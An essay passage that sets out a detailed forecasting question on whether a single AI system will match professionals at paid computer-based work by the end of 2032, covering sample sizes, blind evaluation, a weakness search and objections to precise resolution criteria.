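The forecast question "Will one AI system match professionals at computer-based work by the end of 2032?" is meant to help governments decide how soon to prepare for the replacement of office workers. The system must be a single one that any paying customer can use on 31 December 2032, with the same tools for every project and at no more than the professionals' fee. It is tested on 1,900 projects drawn at random from work that clients paid for in 2032, with 190 in each of ten groups: software, data analysis, design, video, writing and translation, accounting, law, engineering, customer support and teaching. Clients answer questions during the project, and at least a fifth of the projects last two weeks or more and have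 instructions that change along the way. For every project, a professional in that field gets the same brief, files and deadline. Three other professionals act as evaluators and, without knowing which result is whose, decide by majority whether a client should accept each one. Question 1 is whether the system's overall acceptance rate is no more than 5 points below the professionals'. Question 2 is whether a system that passes question 1 is also no more than 15 points below them in every group. Question 3 is whether a system that passes question 2 also passes a search for weaknesses by a tester, who gets 2,000 paid hours and may propose five kinds of computer-based work. Clients who have not seen the system's results supply 100 new projects of each kind, and the system fails if, on any kind, evaluators accept at least 80 per cent of the professionals' results and the system's rate is at least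 20 points lower. Questions 1 and 2 use one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. Institute A publishes the rates for every group by 31 December 2033, and Institute B has another year if A can't. A panel of five, named when the question opens, settles disputes by majority. If neither institute runs the test, all three questions are annulled.

The sizes come from the same formula. If evaluators accept 80 per cent of the professionals' results, a 15-point margin requires about 190 projects per group to give an equally good system an 80 per cent chance of passing in all ten groups. At $500 a project, the professionals would cost $950,000, before paying any evaluators. Smaller margins would be better but soon become unaffordable, since a 5-point margin in every group would require nine times as many projects.

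The question includes conversations with clients because the Remote Labor Index leaves them out, and long projects because GPT-5 scored zero on storing memories. The question excludes physical work. Anyone who thinks AGI must include manual work would do better to write a separate question about robots than to add a model-car task to this one.

### Objections to precise questions

Precise criteria can measure the wrong thing. All three AGI questions could resolve yes while employers keep their staff, perhaps because the law requires a person to sign the accounts. The 2025 survey shows that forecasters can predict a benchmark score accurately and still misjudge AI's economic effects. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. But they expected three AI companies to have $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the figure was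 $30.4 billion. Part of that error arose because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters assumed would have given only $19.2 billion.

Linked questions help show which requirement failed. A fourth question can ask whether a panel of nine named employers and labor economists will say in 2034 that the system can do most office work. If the panel says no after the other three questions resolve yes, the criteria missed something. Both methods are only partial solutions, because forecasters have to guess the panel's standards and the linked questions can all omit the same requirement.

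Even people may be unable to meet a strict floor. Adults scored below 95 per cent on nearly half of BabyVision's puzzle types, so they would fail a fixed floor of 95 per cent. The floors here are therefore relative to people's scores. The writer can also test a second random group of people as if they were the system. With 235 items per group, these people would usually fail, and the writer would learn that the floor was unfair before any forecaster relied on it.

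No single person would meet the AGI floor, because nobody is a lawyer, an accountant and a video editor at once. That standard is reasonable for a government worried about employment, since employers hire different people for each job. It is too strict for judging whether a machine is as generally intelligent as one person, which needs a different question.

Long questions may also draw few forecasters, but the evidence for this is weak. Metaculus' long "weakly general" AI question drew more than thirty times as many forecasters as its simple one about ImageNet accuracy. An exciting title probably matters more than the length of the text. The greater danger is that people forecast after reading only the title. In the 2025 survey, the further information on RE-Bench implied a maximum average score of about 1.82, yet some people forecast higher scores, and Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't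 considered the limit. A forecasting site could reject impossible answers and ask people to say how the question would resolve in two imagined outcomes before they enter a probability. Fewer people would finish, but they would all be forecasting the same question.
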